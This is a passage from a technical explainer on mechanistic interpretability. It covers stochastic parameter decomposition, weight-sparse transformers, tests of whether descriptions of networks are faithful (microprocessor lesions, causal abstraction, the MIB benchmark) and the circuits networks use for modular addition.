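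In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons learned 100 functions, one for each input. Each function left negative inputs unchanged and doubled positive ones. The network had to spread each function over several neurons that also helped compute other functions, but the method still found a component for each function. It did so even when the neurons were divided between two layers, although more of the components then mixed two functions.

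This method is far too expensive for a language model, since every component takes as much memory as the network itself. The results also depended heavily on *k*, which nobody would know in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made three changes:

1. They divided each weight matrix into small pieces that read one direction and write one direction. For example, a piece that reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes (0, 1) responds to the activations (3, 1) by adding 2.6 × (0, 1) = (0, 2.6). Researchers can combine pieces into full components later.
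2. Instead of fixing *k*, they trained a small network for each piece to predict its causal importance *g*, a number from 0 (the piece is not needed on this input) to 1 (it is essential). A penalty keeps these numbers low.
3. They multiplied each piece by a random number between *g* and 1, and required the output to stay the same. A piece with an importance of 0 must therefore be harmless whether it is absent, present or partly present.

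The random numbers catch mistakes that removing all the unneeded pieces together would miss. Suppose one piece adds 5 points to the score of "Paris" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score, so both count as needed. The same rule discourages needless combinations like the "blue square" features in large dictionaries. On a blue square, a piece for blue circles would respond to the blue and disturb the output whenever it was switched on.

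In the toy networks that store many inputs in few numbers, this method recovered the right directions with a similarity of 1.000, and sizes within about 3 per cent. It also worked on a network that spread its functions over three layers. But its result for the network with 50 neurons differed from the older method's. The older method had divided the weights leading out of the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function, whereas the new one found a single operation with 50 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result came from a poor choice of *k*. They had not been sure which answer was right, so the true parts of even a toy network aren't always known. The new method also produces the wrong number of pieces when its penalty on importance is badly chosen.

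### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this method to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues then decomposed all of a language model with four layers and 67 million weights except its table of tokens. They added an adversary, a program that searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unneeded pieces.

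The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972. On average, about 205 of these mattered at each token. When the researchers kept only the pieces judged to matter, perplexity rose from about 15 to 19 or 20, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that perplexity after roughly a tenth of its training, so the omitted pieces contain a lot of what it learned.

The adversary exposed a larger weakness, which is that removing some combinations of "unneeded" pieces matters very much. After 20 steps of searching, it could change the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that nobody may ever want to remove those combinations, and that a perfect score could require including random noise in the description. They also think a much better score than theirs is possible.

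With between half and four times the original capacity, the method always used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, by a slightly different count. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, finds more pieces when it has more capacity. This suggests that the network limits the number of pieces. But two runs with different random starts found different sets of pieces. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the best matches between runs had an average similarity of only about 0.5. Some of this difference may be harmless, because an operation with several dimensions can be divided into pieces in many ways, but nobody has shown that the 9,972 pieces are the model's only correct set of parts.

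The pieces did show how attention heads share a behaviour, which a study of single heads would have missed. Several heads in the second layer attend to the previous token, one most strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of pieces spread across the heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. The right unit for describing this behaviour is therefore larger than a head but smaller than the whole layer.

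They also edited the model by hand, using a piece that was active at the start of emoticons. They changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional retraining on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects. They had chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them.

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey described the four-layer model as the largest anyone had fully decomposed. The approach's developers call it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in a forum post also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. That seems optimistic, given what the adversary could do to a model smaller than GPT-2 small.

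For larger models, a partial decomposition may be enough. Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the weights needed for chosen texts and leave the rest in one large component. They tried this on a 12-layer model with two lines of Python that load the libraries numpy and pandas, usually shortened to "np" and "pd". The method found 248 pieces. When they swapped what two pairs of pieces wrote, the model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. This is strong evidence for those pieces, because training had not prepared them for being swapped, although a memorised abbreviation is an easy test case.

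### Operations and states

A feature describes a state, such as the presence of information about Paris in the residual stream, while a parameter component describes an operation that reads some information and writes something else. Goodfire, a company that develops these methods, points out that we can know a model has a "Paris feature" without knowing how the model constructs or uses it.

The difference affects how many parts we need. Suppose a layer applies the same rotation to every vector it receives. A transcoder can describe the layer's effects with more and more features, one for each kind of vector, and still leave some error. Braun and colleagues argue that a single component would describe the rotation completely, because splitting it would not reduce the number of operations needed.

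In practice, the two kinds of description are more similar than this suggests. Researchers still name a piece by reading the texts on which it matters, just as they name a feature. Bushnaq and colleagues also drew graphs of how strongly pieces influence one another, but they acknowledge that nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. The graph leaves out how the pieces combine inside a neuron, where the function *g* from the formulas for GPT-2 small acts on their sum.

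### Training a network to be simple

Another approach is to change the network until it has a simple description. In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections, much as Clune and colleagues did in simulated evolution. The network minimises

prediction error + λ × (the sum of |w| × d over all connections)

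where *w* is a connection's weight, *d* is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 2 costs as much as a weight of 1 over a distance of 1. Ordinary training changes weights gradually and rarely moves a whole neuron's role to a better place, so the program also swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens their connections. On simple tasks, such as calculating two unrelated formulas, the networks separated into parts that one could see in a drawing. Soligo and colleagues later favoured sparse, local connections in their grid-moving networks, and found separate modules for movement along each axis.

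In November 2025, OpenAI researchers applied a stricter rule to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performed well enough with every other part fixed at its average activation.

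A sparse model and a dense one, in which most weights are not zero, predicted code equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size. Its circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

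Simplifying the circuits this way makes the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights predicts code better and has simpler circuits, but it is very inefficient to train and run. OpenAI's researchers doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones, and they have not yet kept circuits this simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights.

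In a weight-sparse network, even a single weight can be a useful unit of description. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Describing a network by its individual weights is therefore uninformative when each weight does many things, but not in every network.

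### Whether ordinary training favours modules

Ordinary training doesn't penalise connections, but it might still favour modules. In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq, Jake Mendel and colleagues proposed an argument for this based on the loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights has a height equal to the network's error. Where the landscape has flat directions, some changes to the weights leave the error the same, which researchers call degeneracy.

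For example, a module that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 could multiply by 1 and then by 6 instead without changing the result. But if a second module uses the intermediate value, this change halves what the second module receives, so its weights must also change to keep the behaviour the same. Modules that don't interact can vary independently, so many more settings of the weights tend to produce the same behaviour, and training should be more likely to end up at one of them.

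Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues present this as a heuristic argument. It compares only networks that perform equally well, so it gives no reason to expect modules where a task requires its parts to interact. It also assumes that training favours degenerate solutions. This assumption comes from singular learning theory, whose firmest results are for an idealised learner with a great deal of data, and the usual way of training a network may behave differently. Degeneracy can also favour less modular networks, because a network that computes something once and shares the result can leave other weights unused.

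The same group developed a way of describing activations that removes some of this degeneracy. With it, they found sparser interactions in small networks but no substantial improvement in language models. The argument makes weakly interacting modules more plausible than biology alone did, but it doesn't predict how separate they should be.

### From simplified networks to ordinary ones

Biologists study fruit flies because they are simpler and easier to breed than people. Many genes that guide a fly's development have counterparts in humans, but a fly's anatomy is a poor guide to a person's. Similarly, some findings from a simplified network may not apply to a more complex one.

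Two networks are more likely to share a procedure than the parts that carry it out. One of OpenAI's sparse models determines how to close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If a single bracket contributes 1, the average is 0.1 after 10 tokens and 0.01 after 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This suggests that they use a similar procedure, although they could fail for another reason.

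The size and separateness of the circuits should not carry over to dense models, because the training rule produced both properties. A circuit with nine connections in a sparse model is no evidence that a dense model has one too, and comparing the two kinds of model suggests that dense models usually don't.

OpenAI's researchers are trying to link the two kinds of model directly. They train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. The training aims to make a mixture of sparse and dense layers predict text as the dense model does. The results are preliminary, and matching predictions would not prove that the two models work in the same way. A stronger test would be to change one neuron in the sparse model, translate the change through a bridge, and check whether the dense model's behaviour changes as the sparse circuit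 predicts.

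## Checking that a description is true of the network

When a test supports a description of a neural network, either the description is right or the test was too easy. It is hard to know which, because nobody has the correct description for comparison. One way to address this is to try the same kind of test on a system that people already understand.

### Damaging a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods that neuroscientists use on brains to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and other early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, so a computer could simulate all of them while the chip ran a game. The study used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

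In one experiment they damaged a single transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on. They then checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture:

| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

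None of the 186 transistors was designed for a particular game, because the chip came out in 1975, before any of these games existed. It would therefore be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors", even though one of each would make a double dissociation. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, which any program can use. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that adds large numbers while it starts up. Damage to the transistors that handle the highest digit would then stop only Donkey Kong of the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that adds large numbers. Han and colleagues partly guarded against this mistake in language models by finding neurons with one task and then testing them on other tasks of the same kind.

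Other methods were misleading too. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the example transistors Jonas and Kording show is directly involved in setting that brightness. A method that infers influence from timing correctly found that the circuit that decodes instructions affects the chip's status bits. But in Pitfall it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, influences the other registers.

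Engineers describe the same chip in terms of registers, which each store eight binary digits, and an arithmetic logic unit. The chip repeats one cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts the instruction requires. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the arithmetic logic unit adds them, and the result goes to a register or back to memory. With this description, an engineer can work out how the chip will run a game that nobody has tried on it, and can build the adder from different gates without changing what the chip does. An engineer could do neither with the lesion counts. The description also suggests why disabling any one of so many transistors stops all three games, since every program has to fetch and decode instructions.

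Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They add that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. They warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain, and the same caution applies to neural networks, which nobody designed and which may contain nothing as clearly defined as a register. But looking for a specific operation, as they suggest, is useful in networks too.

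### Swapping a value in the algorithm and in the network

Causal abstraction is a precise way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The algorithm is a correct high-level description if changing one of its variables has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the matching part of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it computes (a + b) + c. In other words, it first finds S = a + b and then adds c. We choose two inputs, a base and a source:

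- On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6.
- On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15.

If we run the algorithm on the base input but set S to its value from the source, the result is 9 + 3 = 12. We then make the same change in the network by patching the part we think holds S with its activations from the source input. If the description is right, the network should output 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

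This experiment specifies what the new output should be, unlike an ordinary patching experiment. If the part held only *a*, for example, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

However, these two inputs are a poor choice. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so a network that computes a + (b + c) would also give 12 if the part we swapped held b + c. A different source, (2, 5, 9), separates the two:

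| What the part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem in language models. We can't tell whether a model represents the sentiment of a text separately from its topic if the two always change together in our examples.

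Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match after 930 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 0.93. To judge this figure, we also need to know how often the network is right without any swap and how often a guess would match. If there are two possible answers, guessing scores 0.5.

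The matching part can be a subspace of a layer's activations rather than a group of neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find such a subspace. The method rotates the axes of the activations, as Saha and colleagues did in one of their tests, swaps a few of the new coordinates and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The method is supervised, meaning the researcher has to propose the algorithm and supply its answers.

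Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why comparing outputs isn't enough. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. Behavioural faithfulness can't distinguish (a + b) + c from a + (b + c), because they always give the same output. Swapping an intermediate value between runs can distinguish them if we choose the inputs well.

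### When almost any algorithm fits

A rotation is a fairly simple way to match a network to an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task if the map between them can be as complicated as we like.

The result depends mainly on two of the assumptions. Each layer's activations must still identify the input exactly, and for any given output, each layer must have possible activations that would produce it. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can then identify both inputs from the activations and compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap. It can then insert activations that make the network give that answer, so the map, rather than the network, is carrying out the algorithm.

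Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the second clause repeated the first or the second of the two names. With a flexible map, the interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent in models with random, untrained weights, which can't do the task.

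One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while a rotation's score rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. This suggests that the rotation was detecting something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the restriction in general. Networks seem to represent some things in ways that no rotation can isolate. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

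Testing on new inputs also helps. The flexible map scored badly on sentences with names that were not in its training data. A map that had found a general variable for "which name is repeated" should have worked on new names too.

### Several descriptions of one small network

More than one description can pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check a huge number of candidate descriptions. It had two layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

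They first tried every circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that performed the task perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found, on average, about 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with its activations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

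Two algorithms for this task, "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a", always give the same answer but reach it through different steps. When both inputs are 1, the intermediate values in the first algorithm, "a or b" and "both", are true, while those in the second, "a without b" and "b without a", are false. The two algorithms are therefore different accounts of what the network does on the way to its answer.

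The problem got worse when Méloux and colleagues widened each layer from two neurons to five, as the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions.

Pluralists about levels accept several descriptions of one system, but usually because the descriptions answer different questions, whereas here they are rival answers to the same question. Unlike these pluralists, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation. If they are right, the usual tests don't always identify it.

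The example is extreme, because exclusive or has only four possible inputs (plus some added noise), so there are few cases in which a wrong description could fail. A language model's inputs are far more varied. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

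They don't think choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an explanation. They suggest we could instead accept any description that lets us predict and control the network, which is enough for many practical purposes. We could also require a description to account for the whole network and justify anything it leaves out, or require several kinds of evidence to agree.

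### When the network makes up for the damage

A correct description can also fail a test that removes part of the network, because other parts may compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small, for example, its performance hardly fell because backup heads took over.

Suppose head A normally adds 4 points to the score of the right answer and head B adds 1. If either is missing, the other adds 4. The model's total preference is 5 points, and the result of an experiment depends on what we remove and what we hold fixed:

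| Experiment | Points left | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 4 | 1 |
| Remove B | 4 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 5 |
| Remove A and hold B at its normal output | 1 | 4 |

When heads are removed one at a time, A and B seem to matter equally little, but removing both shows that the answer depends entirely on the pair. Holding B at its normal output while removing A keeps B from compensating, which shows what A usually contributes. An engineer who wants to delete A needs the result in the first row, while someone explaining how the model normally works needs the one in the last.

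An average over many sentences can hide compensation that is strong on only some of them. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs before intervening on it, and predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. In our example, if we think B is a backup for A, we should predict that B's output will rise when A is missing. If the total score falls by only one point and B's output doesn't change, we were wrong about how the two heads are related.

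### Comparing units on the same tasks

Researchers often test a new method on tasks and measures of their own choosing, which makes it hard to compare one unit of analysis with another. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has four tasks:

- choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
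- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
- answering multiple-choice questions about school science

The models are GPT-2 small and three others with up to 8 billion weights. Each input comes with a fixed altered version for patching, because the choice of altered input partly determines what a test measures. If we replace a name with a random one, for example, the test measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not to the other name in the sentence. The final tests use private data, which for the first task contain new names and objects. The benchmark leaves out tasks that a model does badly, because there would be little point in looking for the circuits that perform them. GPT-2 small, for example, answered only 6 per cent of the questions about colours correctly.

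Half of the benchmark compares ways to locate a variable, such as S in our example. The researcher swaps the variable's supposed value between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Subspaces found by distributed alignment search, a supervised method, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than "neurons".

The comparison shows that the algorithm's variables can be found in the network and that the dictionaries don't isolate them well. It doesn't establish that subspaces are better in general, because distributed alignment search was trained on the algorithm's answers, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without any information about which variable people will look for. We also can't infer much from it about how useful features are when nobody has an algorithm in mind.

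The word "neurons" is also misleading, because Mueller and colleagues use it for the entries of an activation vector, such as the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream. Arora and colleagues rejected such entries in favour of the activations of individual neurons. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark whether sparse autoencoder features are better than neurons in Arora and colleagues' sense.

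The other half concerns circuits. Let m(N) be the whole model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the altered input. Let m(C) be the preference when everything outside circuit C has its activations from the altered input, and m(∅) the preference when the whole model does. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If the right answer scores 4 points above the wrong one in the whole model, 4 points below it in the fully patched model and 3 points above it in the circuit, the faithfulness is (3 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.875. A value of 1 means that the right answer's lead is as large in the circuit as in the whole model. The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, starting from 0.1 per cent of the model, and combines the results into two scores. The first is the average faithfulness, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The second is the average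 distance from 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the model, including its weaknesses.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition based on this benchmark. They include scores for similar methods that built circuits either from a model's parts or from the connections between parts. These are the average faithfulness scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

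| Task | Connections | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the name | 2.08 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Questions about colours | 1.05 | 1.87 |
| Easier science questions | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| Harder science questions | 0.98 | 0.26 |

Circuits built from connections scored higher on every task except the questions about colours. This makes sense, because a circuit built from parts has to include all of a part's connections, even if only one of them helps. But a score far above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, probably because it omits parts that work against that answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. So the circuit that scored 2.08 on choosing names is no more accurate than the one that scored 1.87 on colours, and both match the model less closely than the circuits built from connections for arithmetic and science.

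Measured by distance from 1, where 0 is best, randomly chosen connections scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The best methods scored 0.01 for choosing names in Llama and 0.18 for the harder science questions. These scores are much better than chance, but the measure shows only how well a circuit reproduces the model's preferences.

To check whether the methods find the right connections, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to choose names using a known circuit, much as Jonas and Kording used a chip that engineers already understood. Two of the methods that came within 0.03 of GPT-2 small's behaviour ranked a connection in the known circuit above one outside it only 71 and 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Reproducing a model's behaviour almost perfectly is therefore easier than finding the connections responsible for it.

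One team in the competition used non-linear maps to locate variables and improved on earlier results. Sutter and colleagues' experiments give us a reason to run the same maps on an untrained model before concluding that the team has found something in the trained one.

### A list of checks

It makes sense to start with a baseline, since a description that doesn't beat one isn't worth testing further.

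1. *Try a random baseline and a simpler description.* Run the whole procedure on a network with random weights, and again on randomly chosen parts of the real one. If either scores almost as well, the result comes from the method. Then try the simplest rule that might work. If "choose the first name" matches the network's answer on 95 per cent of the test sentences, those sentences can't support anything more elaborate.

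2. *Intervene in both directions.* If patching a head from the sentence about France into the one about Italy raises "Paris", the reverse patch should raise "Rome". If it doesn't, the head may be favouring "Paris" for some reason unrelated to the country. Also remove the part, and separately keep it while patching everything else. A part that can produce the behaviour by itself but makes no difference when removed probably has a backup. One that the behaviour needs but that can't produce it alone may be something general, like a super weight. It is also worth trying a second kind of intervention, since tests that replaced and swapped layers disagreed about which ones were similar.

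3. *Use inputs that played no part in finding the description.* These should include new words and new phrasings, as well as inputs in which the variables change independently. A score that is nearly perfect on familiar names and close to guessing on new ones is a sign of memorisation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of changing a model's activations to make it refuse a request. Success shows that this intervention affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that it will work on a new kind of prompt designed to get round the model's safety training.

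4. *Repeat the training.* Retrain the dictionary or map from a different random start, and test another network if possible. If each run picks out different parts, look for something they share, such as a subspace or a procedure. If they share nothing, the parts may depend on the method. A circuit-finding method in the competition scored 0.02 for choosing names in GPT-2 small, where 0 is perfect, but 0.57 in a Qwen model, where random connections scored 0.72. Its success on GPT-2 small was therefore a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

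5. *Go one level up and one level down.* The microprocessor shows what a wrong level can look like. Damage to more than half of the transistors stopped at least one game, but nobody could have used those effects to predict what would happen in a fourth game. One level up, at the adder, that becomes possible. If predictions on new inputs improve sharply at a neighbouring level, move to that level.

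6. *Measure what remains unexplained, one input at a time.* Suppose a circuit has half the model's preference for the right answer on half the sentences, and one and a half times its preference on the others. The average is exactly 1, although the circuit is wrong about every sentence. So record the errors on individual inputs and look at the worst ones. If they have something in common, for example if the description fails on nearly every sentence with three names, the network probably does something there that the description leaves out.

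## A worked example of addition at several levels

Addition is a good behaviour to describe at several levels because anyone can check the answer and there are many correct ways to reach it. Researchers have studied it closely in small networks and language models, so we can compare descriptions ranging from single weights to a general procedure.

### A small network that adds modulo 113

To add modulo 113, we divide the sum by 113 and keep the remainder, much as we do with 12 on a clock. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this. It reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has 4 attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights.

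The network's weights predict every answer exactly, but so would a list of all 12,769 possible sums. The list is much shorter, so it is a better description of what the network does.

The neurons are more informative. As one of the inputs goes from 0 to 112, a typical neuron's activation rises and falls in regular waves, and the number of complete waves is its frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the formulas, the network's prediction error rose by 3 per cent and its accuracy didn't change.

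These neurons use only five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The 44 neurons with frequency 14 all affect the output along the same two directions, and each of the other four groups has its own two directions, which makes ten in all. The error fell by half when Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions. Removing them and keeping everything else made the network do worse than guessing.

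### One sum by rotation

At each frequency *k*, the network turns a number *a* into an angle of 360° × *k* × *a*/113. With *k* = 14, the angle for 100 is 12.39 full turns, which is equivalent to 140.2° because whole turns make no difference. The angle for 20 is equivalent to 172.0°. Adding the two gives 312.2°, which is also the angle for 7, the correct answer.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, which are (−0.77, 0.64) for 100 and (−0.99, 0.14) for 20. It then combines them in the way these identities describe:

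cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

In our example, the first formula gives (−0.77)(−0.99) − (0.64)(0.14) = 0.67, and the second gives (0.64)(−0.99) + (−0.77)(0.14) = −0.74. These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°.

Each possible answer gets a score equal to the cosine of the difference between its angle and 312.2°. The score for 7 is 1, but the angle for 15 is 309.0°, so its score is 0.998. One frequency is therefore not enough to choose reliably between 7 and 15. The network adds up the scores from all five:

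| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

If all five frequencies count equally, the strongest wrong answers are 23 and 104, each with a total of about 2.6. The real network weights some frequencies more than others. Once those weights were fitted, the sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

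This description lets us predict effects of interventions that we couldn't easily work out from a list of weights. If we remove frequency 35, for example, the lead of 7 over 15 should shrink from 3.6 points to 1.6. But the description doesn't identify the neurons that carry frequency 35, so removing it by deleting neurons requires a lower-level description.

The frequencies also explain a sudden improvement during the network's training. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. The part of its output that depends on the five frequencies had been developing since about pass 1,400, though accuracy alone didn't show this. The sudden improvement came later, while the network was losing what it had memorised.

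### Clocks and pizzas

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. They concluded that the first network rotates angles as in our example, and that the second uses a different method. They called these the clock algorithm and the pizza algorithm.

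An ordinary clock face shows how the pizza algorithm works. To add two numbers, the algorithm places both on the rim and finds the point halfway between them. For 2 and 4, which add up to 6, this point is on the line from the centre towards 3. For 1 and 5, which also add up to 6, it is on the same line but closer to the centre. The numbers 7 and 11 also make 6 on a clock, and their halfway point is on the same line extended through the centre to the other side. Each answer therefore has its own pair of opposite slices, and the network must identify which pair contains the point.

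The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, 8 and 10, but the halfway point is at the centre for both. The pizza algorithm multiplies the clock's score by the distance from the centre to the halfway point. That distance is 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and 0 for 1 and 7.

Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the scores. The score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs in the network with constant attention, but not in the other network. When they reduced the constant-attention network's representation of its inputs to a single frequency, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. This network got only 33 per cent of the sums right with one frequency but 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are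 opposite each other at one frequency usually aren't at another.

The two networks have different mechanisms when described by these formulas. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the networks share a mechanism at a more abstract level. The researchers compare this shared mechanism to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The first remainder narrows it down to 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13, and the second to 2, 7 or 12, so it must be 7.

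We can't divide the numbers modulo 113 into equal groups like this, because 113 is prime, but each frequency produces approximate groups. At frequency 14, the numbers that score almost as well as 7 are 15, 23, 112 and 104, which are 8 or 16 steps from 7 in either direction. The other frequencies produce different groups, and only 7 scores highly at all five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues think that networks find an answer by combining such groups, whether they compute the groups by rotating or by averaging.

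The researchers tested the theory on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Replacing neurons with simple waves usually left accuracy intact, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. Unlike the clock and pizza formulas, the theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, so doubling the modulus should add a fixed number of frequencies rather than double the number. The trained networks fitted this prediction closely. For addition modulo 66, where exact groups exist, the networks tended to use the frequencies that produce them.

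The theory still has gaps. One-layer networks without a learned table of input vectors use a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, far more than other networks use, and McCracken and colleagues can't explain why. Their description is also too abstract for some purposes. Unlike the pizza algorithm, it doesn't explain why a network with constant attention has trouble with opposite numbers.

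Several of the same researchers now doubt that the two networks differ even at the lower level. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied one network of each type that Zhong and colleagues had released. In each network, they analysed the combined inputs to all the neurons with the same frequency. Two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in both networks, and the inputs plotted in those dimensions formed the disc of halfway points that the pizza algorithm uses. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed almost the same pattern with either kind of attention. The researchers conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

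This doesn't refute everything that Zhong and colleagues found, because they measured the networks' final scores rather than the inputs to their neurons. Two networks could start with the same disc and process it differently. To say whether two networks have "the same mechanism", we therefore have to specify both the level of description and the stage of the computation.

### Three accounts of 36 + 59

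Language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with everything else, so their methods may be less tidy. Researchers have described these methods in three ways.

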